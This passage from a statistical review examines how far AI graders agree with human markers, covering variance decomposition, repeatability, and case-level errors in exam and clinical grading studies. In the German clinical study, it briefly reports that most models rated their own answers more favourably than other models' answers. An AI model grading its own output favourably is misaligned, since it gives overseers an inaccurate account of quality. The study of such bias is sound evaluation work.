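The formula for the grouping loss assumes that each case has a true probability, q. *On Individual Risk* (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. One could estimate it from the death rate among people who share his age, sex and smoking habits. Adding his diet or physical activity would put him in a different group, probably with a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that people have no unique true risk, which would explain why valid models can give very different risk estimates for the same person.

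Strong calibration doesn't solve the problem, because it is defined relative to the model's inputs. Two patients with identical inputs can still differ on a variable the model doesn't use, and so belong to groups with different event rates.

The grouping loss also depends on which information we use to define the true probability. If we use only the type of each answer in the earlier example, the loss is 0.04. But the full text of a calculation normally determines whether it is correct. If the same is true of the factual answers, every true probability is 0 or 1, the irreducible loss disappears, and the whole Brier score of 0.21 is grouping loss. For such answers, the 70% reflects only how much the judge has managed to extract from the text.

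Essays are different because qualified markers can disagree about an essay even after reading every word. The true probability could then mean the share of qualified markers who would accept the essay. This share is a real frequency that a researcher can estimate by asking several markers.

Without repeated labels, a judge's probabilities can only be tested on groups of answers. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual probability, but the average outcome in a large group can prove a model wrong. So if two judges both have good calibration curves, but one gives a set of answers an average probability of 90% and the other gives the same set 50%, labelling a reasonably large sample of those answers will show that at least one judge is wrong about that set.

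*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem, since people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. That is a reasonable answer for a company that can list those sets in advance. It helps a student less if their essay belongs to several sets with different rates, because the probability depends on which set is used.

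## How much of the disagreement is the judge's inconsistency, and how much the people's?

Suppose a judge and a teacher give the same essay marks that are three points apart. Either might have given a different mark on a second reading, or they might differ by three points every time because they value different things. Limits of agreement don't separate these causes. Bland and Altman therefore recommend also measuring each method's repeatability, which is how closely it reproduces its own result on the same case. Poor repeatability in either method limits how well the two can agree, so even a perfect new method won't agree with an erratic old one.

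### Random error in the two peak flow meters

The seventeen people who tested the peak flow meters blew into each meter twice. The differences between a person's two readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min on the large meter and 28.2 on the mini meter. Each of these differences contains the random errors of two readings, so halving its variance gives the error variance of one reading. A comparison between the meters uses one reading from each. If random error were the only reason for the meters to differ, the variance of the differences would be

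21.6²/2 + 28.2²/2 = 233 + 398 = 631

and the spread would be √631, or about 25 l/min. The observed spread was 38.8 l/min, which is a variance of 1,505. Random error therefore explains 631/1,505, or 42%, of the variance.

The other 58% comes from people on whom the two meters consistently disagree. For example, the person who blew 178 l/min on the large meter and 259 on the mini got similar readings the second time, 165 and 268. Statisticians call this an interaction between subject and method. Overall bias isn't part of the 58%, because it doesn't affect the spread.

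This split is a rough estimate because it comes from only seventeen people. One person's readings on the mini meter were 364 and 460 l/min, and Bland and Altman suspect a technical fault. Leaving that person out lowers the share of the disagreement due to random error from 42% to about 27%.

### The same split for a judge

For an AI judge, the equation is

variance of the differences = judge's noise + human noise + remainder

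The remainder is the consistent disagreement about particular cases. To estimate the judge's noise, we run the judge twice on the same essays and halve the variance of the differences between runs. We estimate the human noise in the same way, using two people's marks for the same essays. Subtracting both from the total disagreement gives the remainder.

The variance of the differences for the eight essays is 4.29. Suppose the judge's two runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and two teachers' marks differ with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

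| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's noise | 0.8²/2 = 0.32 | 7% |
| Human noise | 1.6²/2 = 1.28 | 30% |
| Remainder | 4.29 − 1.60 = 2.69 | 63% |

Averaging many runs of this judge would reduce the spread only from 2.07 points to 1.99. Averaging many teachers' marks as well would reduce it to 1.64, but more repetition would not reduce it further. The remainder isn't necessarily the judge's error, since teachers with the same training may all undervalue the same essay.

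Human noise, measured this way, may include lasting differences of taste between teachers as well as each teacher's inconsistency. Separating the two would require each teacher to mark the same essays twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that existing benchmarks for judging generated text lack such repeat marks. We therefore know much more about how often AI judges contradict themselves than about how often people do.

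### How often judges contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges, three times each, with the same prompts and settings. The judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source on the SummaC benchmark, and chose between chatbot conversations on MT-Bench. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

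| Judge | With itself, SummaC | With itself, MT-Bench | With people, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons. People didn't agree well with each other on this benchmark either (alpha = 0.48).

Two noisy measurements can't correlate more highly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we apply this rule loosely to alpha, Qwen3's agreement with people could be at most √(0.56 × 0.48), or 0.52, and it was 0.43. Llama's could be at most 0.36, and it was 0.24. The judges' inconsistency and people's disagreement with each other could therefore account for most of the gap between these scores and perfect agreement.

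Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer cases and many more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models since surpassed by newer ones, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. They also scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The flip rate for a question is the share of runs in which the judge's verdict differed from its most common one.

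The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions never produced a flip. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%. Judgments were stable on knowledge and role-play questions, and most of the flips came from coding, writing and reasoning questions.

Verdicts would change on a second run more often than the roughly one in seven that Yagubyan infers from the average. If a judge prefers one answer in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time.

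On the 10-point scale, the judges' repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Two runs could therefore differ by up to 1.7 points (the 95% limit, 1.96 × √2 × 0.6). This noise made up 45% of the variance in scores, a high share partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the judge's verdicts more stable. A single run matched the majority of the 50 runs 87% of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, a vote needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These percentages measure how well a few runs predict the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

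Small changes to the instructions also affect verdicts. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the scale, asking six models to score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. It then converted the scores to a common range and measured each model's agreement with itself across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for toxicity ratings but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers.

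### Repeatable is not the same as right

A common remedy for inconsistency is to set the model's temperature to zero. A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so in principle it gives the same verdict every time.

Suppose a judge with ordinary sampling has a 70% chance of failing an answer that deserves to pass. If temperature zero picks the more likely verdict, the judge fails that answer every time. This removes the judge's noise from the variance split but moves the error into the remainder. The judge also becomes right every time on answers it had a 70% chance of judging correctly, so overall accuracy can rise or fall.

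Accuracy barely changed when Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off sampling on SummaC, falling by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the drops was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, though they conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance. A majority vote of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. The vote may do better because the judges reason before giving a verdict. Taking the most probable word at each step can lead to an improbable conclusion, whereas a vote selects the most common conclusion.

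Li and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1. On the 0 to 5 scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people stayed between 0.78 and 0.82, and Llama 3.3's between 0.74 and 0.77.

Yagubyan's judges were not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still flipped half the time on one question. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in how OpenAI's servers process requests, but the order of the answers could also be a cause. The main experiment shuffled the order between runs, and if the temperature-zero runs did too, a judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%. Position preference can also make a judge more consistent, and it accounted for some of the consistency of Norman and colleagues' judge with a reliability of 0.99.

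Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges at temperature zero. Instead of repeating the same prompt, they made trivial changes to it, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. They analysed the scores with a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a score of at least k is

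P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, β is the quality at which a score of k or higher becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the score depends on quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and its own β for every score, but θ is the same for all versions. The judge's reliability is then the share of the variance in the estimates of θ that is not estimation error:

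reliability = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average error variance)

Choi and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 acceptable. They also measure sensitivity to the prompt by how much the range of quality within each score changes from one version of the prompt to another, with a limit of 0.1. No judge met both standards on every criterion. More detailed instructions tended to reduce sensitivity to wording but helped reliability less.

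The judges that rated AI-generated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, among the highest in the study. Yet their scores barely correlated with human ratings of the same images, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for text. Choi and colleagues describe θ as genuine quality, but they estimate it entirely from the judge's own scores, so anything the judge responds to consistently counts as quality, even if it is a mistake. For the images, nearly all the disagreement with people must come from human noise and the remainder, and running the judge again would not reduce either.

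### When the people disagree

Disagreement among people can make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond correlation*, using datasets in which several people had labelled each case. In one, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, and its label was the majority of 20 runs.

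| Agreement among the five people | Share of cases | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The first row suggests that the judge agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. But when all five people chose the same label, the judge chose a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar dataset. These disagreements are the ones where the judge is most likely to be wrong, but they don't show in the overall figure because the judge does better than people on the uncertain cases.

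When people disagree, a judge can easily agree with them more than they agree with each other. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question, their agreement with each other is zero, but a coin toss will always match one of them, so it agrees with people half the time. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a judge that chose labels at random, and it also looked better the more uncertain cases the data contained.

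However, the second row exaggerates the judge's weakness. The alpha between people is 1.00 only because Elangovan and colleagues selected the cases on which all five agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of those labels too, so the gap between the judge and a new person would be smaller than 0.17.

The judge was also very consistent in cases where three or fewer people agreed. Its repeated labels had an alpha of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for people's labels. Coefficients such as alpha are based on the assumption that raters' errors are mostly random and will show up as disagreement. Elangovan and colleagues explain that a machine's errors are more often systematic, so it repeats them and they don't show up as disagreement.

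### More than one defensible answer

Some human disagreement isn't error. Elangovan and colleagues contrast judging whether one sentence follows from another, which usually has one right answer, with judging how readable a text is, which depends on the reader. Guerdan and colleagues study a related problem, rating indeterminacy, in which even one person may consider several ratings correct for the same item.

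Suppose that 60% of qualified markers would pass an essay and 40% would fail it. No judge can agree with a randomly chosen marker more than 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen markers agree only 52% of the time, because they both pass the essay 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time. In general, if a share p of markers holds the majority view, a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random marker with probability p. Two random markers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than p.

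A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other just by giving the most common opinion. Its users often want that opinion, but it means that every essay of this kind gets a pass, although 40% of markers would have failed it. The comparison also can't show that the judge understands essays better than a marker does.

For such tasks, Elangovan and colleagues compare the distribution of the judge's labels with that of people's labels. Their measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A judge that passed the essay in 60% of its runs would do much better by this measure than one that passed it every time. The measure suits someone who wants to predict how a group of readers will react. But a student who needs a single mark is better off with the majority verdict than with one drawn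 at random, so the best judge by this measure may not be the best for grading.

### Why an averaged panel flatters the judge

Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with the average score of several people. The average is a better reference than one person's score, but comparing this agreement with the agreement between two individual people gives the judge an unfair advantage.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points for true quality, 1 point for each person's errors, and 1.3 points for the judge's errors, and that all the errors are independent.

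| Comparison | Spread of the differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 1.41 | 0.69 |
| Judge with the average of 12 people | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Judge with one person | 1.64 | 0.63 |
| One person with the average of 11 others | 1.04 | 0.82 |

The first two rows make the judge look more accurate than a person, although its errors are 30% larger. The difference between two people contains two full human errors, whereas the difference between the judge and the panel contains the judge's error and only a twelfth of the human error variance. With m people on the panel, the judge looks at least as good as a person whenever

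judge's error variance ≤ (2 − 1/m) × one person's error variance

With a large panel, the judge's error variance can be almost twice a person's. A fair test compares the judge and a person against the same reference, which could be one other person, as in the first and third rows, or a panel that excludes the person being compared.

In their study of grading scales, Li and colleagues compared six models with the average scores of twelve graduate students on 150 items from six benchmarks. On the 0 to 5 scale, the twelve students' average had an intraclass correlation of 0.957. A standard formula converts this into the reliability of one student's scores:

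0.957 / (12 − 11 × 0.957) = 0.65

We should expect the same agreement between two students. The six models' agreement with the student average ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, and five exceeded 0.65. But a single student should have an agreement of about 0.77 with the average of the other eleven, and only GPT-4o (0.82) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.78) exceeded that.

Li and colleagues report that the 0 to 5 scale gave the best agreement when they averaged the models' scores as well. The intraclass correlation between the people's average and the models' average was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for 0 to 10 and 0.84 for 0 to 100. The correlation varied much more between tasks. On the 0 to 5 scale, it was 0.91 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0.58 for judging summaries, even though the average error was about 10% of the scale for both. One likely reason is that the summaries varied less in quality.

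### Can a judge stand in for one person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that avoids the unfair comparison. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 cases. The test sets one person aside, measures how well that person's labels and the judge's labels each match those of the others, and repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it does well against at least half of the people, by a test of statistical significance.

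Because the judge costs less than a person, Calderon and colleagues recommend giving it an allowance of 0.15 when it would replace skilled workers and 0.1 when it would replace untrained crowdworkers. A judge can therefore pass while matching the group slightly less well than the person it replaces. They tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

The requirement that the same people label every case is often hard to meet. *AltRA-Test* (2026) relaxes it by repeatedly drawing random samples of cases and a fixed number of human labels for each case. In each sample, it replaces one human label with the judge's and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 cases are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world setups.

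Both tests measure whether a judge fits into a group of people, not whether the group is right. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*. They used 631 answers by German students of economics, medicine and related subjects. Two to five trained people had marked each answer on a detailed rubric. The researchers replaced one person at a time with one of 15 open models, using many different prompts. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one replacement kept alpha the same or raised it. A model could replace a person on 90 of the criteria according to the test of Calderon and colleagues.

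The 91 successes are best cases, and only 14.6% of all the replacements left agreement undiminished. For most criteria, Baumartz and colleagues tried about 50 combinations of model and prompt in place of each person, then reported whether any succeeded on the same answers. With three people, that is about 150 attempts per criterion, so some could succeed by luck. Testing the chosen combinations on new answers would show how many of them succeed again.

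The human markers also agreed too little to set a high standard for the judge. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones reached even a tentatively acceptable alpha. On one economics task, the alpha for whether an answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, mainly because one marker differed from the rest. Replacing such a marker with almost any sensible judge raises agreement. Baumartz and colleagues found that models generally matched people more easily on tasks where people agreed less. They also note that agreement can rise because a judge replaces the only person who was right, or fall because the judge is more accurate than the people.

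The markers' disagreements partly cancelled when Baumartz and colleagues averaged the criteria into a total score. On the same economics task, alpha was 0.31 or lower for four of the six criteria in the total, but 0.65 for the total. A model could therefore match the markers' totals quite well even if the marks for individual criteria were unreliable, whether the model or the people gave them.

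## What do case-by-case studies of AI graders find?

Most studies of AI graders report only how well the scores match overall. Few publish the spread of the errors, the limits of agreement or the scores themselves, which readers need to see how far off individual scores are. The studies that do publish such data have mixed results. Several graders had almost no bias but made large errors on individual cases, as Gemini 3 Flash did on the Cambridge psychology assignments. One grader matched its human marker closely on most exams, and another was badly wrong even on average.

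### Right about the class, wrong about the answers

In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 1,200 exam answers in which second-year students wrote short Linux commands. Each question was worth 0.25 to 1.25 points, and exam grades ran from 0 to 10. Three instructors independently marked every answer using the same rubric as the models.

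GPT-5.2's average exam grade was 5.40, almost identical to the instructors' 5.41. But its marks on single answers were off by 0.132 points on average, the largest error of the four models. Two instructors typically differed by only 0.028 points.

GPT-5.2 gave far more partial credit than the instructors did. The instructors gave full marks to about 557 answers and zero to about 350, while GPT-5.2 gave full marks to 381 and zero to 213. The class average was almost unchanged because GPT-5.2 marked good answers down and bad answers up, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

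Gemini 3.0 Pro was the most accurate of the four, with a bias of −0.014 points and an average absolute error of 0.100 points, which is 8% of the marks for the largest questions and 40% for the smallest. The paper does not report limits of agreement, but the spread of the errors must be at least about 0.10 points, because root mean squared error is never smaller than average absolute error. The spread is probably much larger. Both Gemini and the instructors gave mostly zeros and full marks, so Gemini probably matched the instructors exactly on many answers and made big errors on a smaller number.

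Disagreement among the instructors explains little of this. Their marks correlated at 0.949 with each other, so an equally reliable fourth instructor's marks should correlate at about 0.97 with the average of the three, compared with 0.888 for Gemini's.

Some of the errors occurred because the models marked each answer in isolation, although some questions built on earlier ones. For example, they sometimes penalised a student for using a file name that differed from the official solution, even when the student had correctly created that file in a previous answer.

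Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues also conclude that agreement falls steadily as questions get harder, but their figures hardly support this. Gemini's intraclass correlation was 0.894 on the easiest of four levels and 0.883 on the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 did worst on the second-easiest level.

### Nineteen points either way

*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a handwritten electronics quiz that included circuit sketches. Each model marked every quiz three times, and a further call to that model merged the results. One lecturer supplied the reference grades, out of 100. The class had only about 15 students, though the percentages in the results are consistent with 18 quizzes.

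GPT-5.2 had a bias of just 0.2 points. Its absolute differences from the lecturer had a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 5.9, from which we can calculate the limits of agreement. The mean squared difference is 7.8² + 5.9², or about 95.7. Because the bias is so small, the standard deviation of the signed differences is about √95.7, or 9.8 points, which puts the limits at about −19 and 19. If the lecturer would give a quiz 60, GPT-5.2 might give it anything from 41 to 79.

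The researchers also varied how they gave the model the lecturer's solution. The spreads below are calculated from their figures for each repetition of the experiment.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | +6.4 | 10.6 |
| Solution as an image | +4.0 | 9.2 |
| Solution converted to text | +0.2 | 9.8 |

Providing the solution as text removed nearly all the bias but reduced the spread by less than a point. A student could still expect almost as large an error as before, so the drop in bias alone would greatly overstate how much the marking had improved.

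Gemini 3 Pro's bias averaged 0.3 points over three repetitions, but the individual biases were 3.0, −2.7 and 0.7 points. The spread was about 18 points in the second repetition, twice as large as in the other two. These figures are consistent with Gemini marking a single quiz 60 or 70 points too low.

Perš and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and consider the system plausible for short practice tests. One lecturer marked each quiz once, so nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from the lecturer's own inconsistency.

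### Two doctors, 2.4 or 18.6 points apart

*AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for every case. Seven medical students and doctors each interviewed an AI-simulated patient with weak legs. Five physicians scored each transcript on 25 items worth up to five points each, and GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro each scored it five times. The table shows the average scores and how much each model's average differed from the physicians'.

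| Participant | Physicians | GPT-o1 Pro | Difference | GPT-5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student 1 | 48.0 | 46.4 | −1.6 | 46.0 | −2.0 |
| Medical student 2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | −1.4 | 64.6 | −0.4 |
| Resident 1 | 47.0 | 46.8 | −0.2 | 50.0 | +3.0 |
| Resident 2 | 53.4 | 46.8 | −6.6 | 51.0 | −2.4 |
| Resident 3 | 47.2 | 47.6 | +0.4 | 44.0 | −3.2 |
| Senior doctor 1 | 56.4 | 58.0 | +1.6 | 49.2 | −7.2 |
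| Senior doctor 2 | 58.8 | 55.6 | −3.2 | 67.8 | +9.0 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 52.1 | −1.6 | 53.2 | −0.5 |

GPT-5 Pro had a smaller bias than GPT-o1 Pro but nearly twice the spread, 5.2 points compared with 2.7. Its limits of agreement were −10.6 and 9.7, compared with −6.9 and 3.7 for GPT-o1 Pro. (The paper's text gives biases exactly two points higher than its table of scores implies, but the spreads match.) GPT-5 Pro was also slightly more repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 across runs compared with 0.77. Choosing a judge by bias or repeatability would therefore have favored GPT-5 Pro, even though its individual scores strayed further from the physicians' scores.

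The physicians scored the two senior doctors 2.4 points apart, and GPT-5 Pro scored them 18.6 points apart. The physicians' averages only ranged from 47 to 65 on the 125-point scale, so an error of ten points is more than half of that range.

The paper's correlations, 0.90 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.87 for GPT-5 Pro, are across the 25 items of the scale, not across the seven people. They mainly show that the models and the physicians agreed on which skills the group as a whole did well. Across the seven people, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.83.

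Part of GPT-5 Pro's spread may come from the physicians. Their five scores for the second senior doctor had a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so even their average has a standard error of about 5 points. GPT-5 Pro also received three or four transcripts in a single prompt, which may have exaggerated the contrasts between them. GPT-o1 Pro received one at a time. However, these limits apply to an average of five GPT-5 Pro runs, and a single run would have limits of roughly 12.5 points either way.

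Repeatable scores can also miss what a test is meant to measure. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably* (2026), a pilot study of surgical stitching, the models' ratings were repeatable but failed to detect improvement from training.

### Twenty exams with narrow limits

The closest agreement with a human marker comes from a university course in computer graphics. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten exams, each worth 20 marks, in a mix of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the exams without seeing Claude's marks.

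The correlation between Claude's marks and the human ones was 0.97. Claude was too generous by 0.68 marks on average, and the spread of the differences was also 0.68. AlGhamdi subtracts Claude's marks from the human ones and reports limits of −2.01 and 0.66. Subtracting the human marks from Claude's gives −0.66 and 2.01, so Claude might give an exam up to two marks more than AlGhamdi would, or 0.7 fewer. (The paper's discussion reverses the two directions.) Two marks can change a student's grade, since the boundaries are at 10, 14 and 17. These limits are still much narrower than those for the electronics quiz, even as a share of the scale.

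They may be too narrow. Before calculating them, AlGhamdi compared the two sets of marks and changed 18 marks for individual questions. Eight were human marks raised to match Claude's, seven were Claude's marks that AlGhamdi judged wrong, and three were human marks for one student's drawings. Correcting the human marks may improve the reference, but correcting Claude's removes some of the errors the study was meant to measure.

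AlGhamdi made no such changes to a second sample of 15 exams. There Claude was too generous by 1.18 marks, and its average absolute error was 1.45 marks, compared with 0.85 in the first sample. The correlation was still 0.95. The paper gives no spread for this sample, but the correlation sets a minimum. If the judge's marks have a standard deviation of s, the spread is at least

s × √(1 − r²) = 3.68 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 1.15

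Allowing for rounding in the correlation, the minimum is about 1.1 marks, so the limits would be at least as wide as −1.0 to 3.3.

Claude marked these 15 exams again a week later. The intraclass correlation between the two runs was 0.96, and no total changed by more than two marks. The standard deviations of the two runs and their correlation imply that the differences had a spread of about 1.1 marks. Dividing by √2 gives the random error of one run, about 0.75 marks. This is more than the 0.68 spread of the differences between Claude and AlGhamdi in the first sample, even though that spread should also include AlGhamdi's own random error and any lasting disagreements. The samples are small and contain different exams, but the comparison is another reason to expect wider limits on new exams.

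Even in the first sample, the total marks were much more accurate than the marks for single questions. The average absolute errors for all the questions add up to 2.8 marks per exam, but the totals were off by only 0.85 because most of the errors cancelled within each exam. Errors that cancel are fine for a student who only needs a grade, but less so for one who wants to know which answers were wrong.

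Accuracy also varied by question type. Claude matched AlGhamdi on 99 of 100 multiple-choice marks but on only 11 of 20 drawing questions. In the second sample, it repeated its own mark on 5 of 15 drawing questions. Its explanation was fully accurate in 3 of the 11 cases where a drawing lost marks. Yet the weighted kappa for drawings was 0.74, slightly higher than for written answers, so kappa alone would not have revealed these problems.

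Some errors were specific to handwriting. One student circled the right option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. Claude took the crossed-out option as the answer and gave the mark, although it had handled the same kind of correction properly elsewhere in that exam. It also gave credit to several answers that used the right technical words without explaining the idea.

### When the average is wrong too

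*Automated scoring of student videos in medical education* (Kıyak, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with one experienced teacher on 139 video presentations. The teacher's scores averaged 62.0 out of 95. With only the marking guide in its prompt, Gemini averaged 87.7, which was 25.7 points above the teacher's average. When told to mark like a critical expert, it averaged 53.5, or 8.5 points below the teacher's average.

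Anyone who checked the average would see that neither version is an accurate judge. But some wording between the two would presumably bring the bias close to zero without necessarily making the judge any better at telling good videos from bad ones. So if a team has adjusted the prompt until the averages matched, a small bias is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

Subtracting the bias would not be enough here. Gemini's scores with the first prompt had a standard deviation of 8.0 points, compared with 13.6 for the teacher's. Even if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated, their differences would have a standard deviation of 13.6 − 8.0, or 5.6 points, so the limits of agreement after the correction would be at least 11 points either way. For the second prompt, the same calculation gives at least 6 points.

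The size of these biases may not carry over to other videos. The study left out 152 of the 291 submissions because of missing consent, problems with slides or technical faults.

### When only the average error is known

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five models with human experts on four tasks. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1's average absolute error was 13.4% of the scale on school essays, 12.0% on biology answers, 9.8% on judging whether chatbots had produced harmful content, and 3.8% on logs of AI agents trying to order DNA.

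The report's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is the improvement over weaker AI graders, not the size of the errors. On harmful content, for instance, the error fell from 34.6% with Prometheus, an older model built for grading, to 9.8% with GPT-4.1.

An average absolute error is more informative about single cases than a bias, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The DNA logs are scored from 0 to 6, so an average error of 3.8% is 0.23 points. That could mean 23% of the scores are off by one point, or 4% are off by six. A judge with the second pattern would be much more dangerous to rely on for any one log.

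Dev and colleagues also asked a few non-experts to grade some of the same work. Their average error was 15.9% on essays and 18.7% on biology answers, somewhat worse than GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's advantage on biology was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between graders. Six people took part in total, so these comparisons are weak evidence about non-experts in general.

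In some cases, the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1's error on harmful content rose from 9.8% to 46.9% after an automatic tool rewrote its prompt.

### Agreement without the experts' caution

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge whether 3,800 answers to medical questions were correct. Ten physicians supplied the reference labels. All ten rated a core set of 200 answers, and two rated each of the rest, with another physician settling disagreements. Five of the models had also written the answers, and four of those five rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did.

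The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians, compared with 0.709 for a physician measured against the other physicians. This comparison is fair, and it is good evidence that Gemini judged these answers about as well as a physician would. Even so, if half the answers were correct and Gemini passed half of them, a kappa of 0.694 would mean it disagreed with the reference on about 15% of the answers.

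The physicians could decline to give a verdict, and did so more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine models declined in at most 0.51% of cases, and the two strongest judges never did. Their verdicts on the hardest questions therefore looked as definite as those on the easiest.

Cong and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar gap for summaries. Expert and AI estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.69, but their estimates of which cases were hard to judge correlated at only 0.09. An AI judge can therefore agree with experts about quality without agreeing about which verdicts are doubtful. The second correlation may be low partly because experts disagree with each other about difficulty, as the physicians in the German study did (alpha = 0.208).

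### The results side by side

The table gives every bias as judge minus reference. "At least" marks lower bounds that follow from the minimum possible spread, and a dash means the figure can't be calculated from the published numbers.

| Study | Judge and task | Cases | Human markers | Bias | Limits of agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro, Linux answers (0.25 to 1.25 points) | 1,200 | 3 | −0.01 | At least −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.89 |
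| Perš and colleagues | GPT-5.2, electronics quiz (100) | About 18 | 1 | +0.2 | −19 to 19 | – |
| Takahashi and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro, interviews (125) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | −10.6 to 9.7 | 0.83 |
| Takahashi and colleagues | GPT-o1 Pro, interviews (125) | 7 | 5 | −1.6 | −6.9 to 3.7 | 0.92 |
| AlGhamdi, some marks changed | Claude Opus 4.6, exams (20) | 20 | 1 | +0.7 | −0.7 to 2.0 | 0.97 |
| AlGhamdi, no marks changed | Claude Opus 4.6, exams (20) | 15 | 1 | +1.2 | At least −1.0 to 3.3 | 0.95 |
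| Kıyak and colleagues, marking guide only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, videos (95) | 139 | 1 | +25.7 | At least 14.7 to 36.7 | – |
| Kıyak and colleagues, critical prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, videos (95) | 139 | 1 | −8.5 | At least −14.8 to −2.2 | – |
| Dev and colleagues | GPT-4.1, essays (1 to 6) | 235 | 2 to 3 | – | – | – |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, medical answers (correct or not) | 3,800 | 2 to 10 | – | – | Kappa 0.69 |

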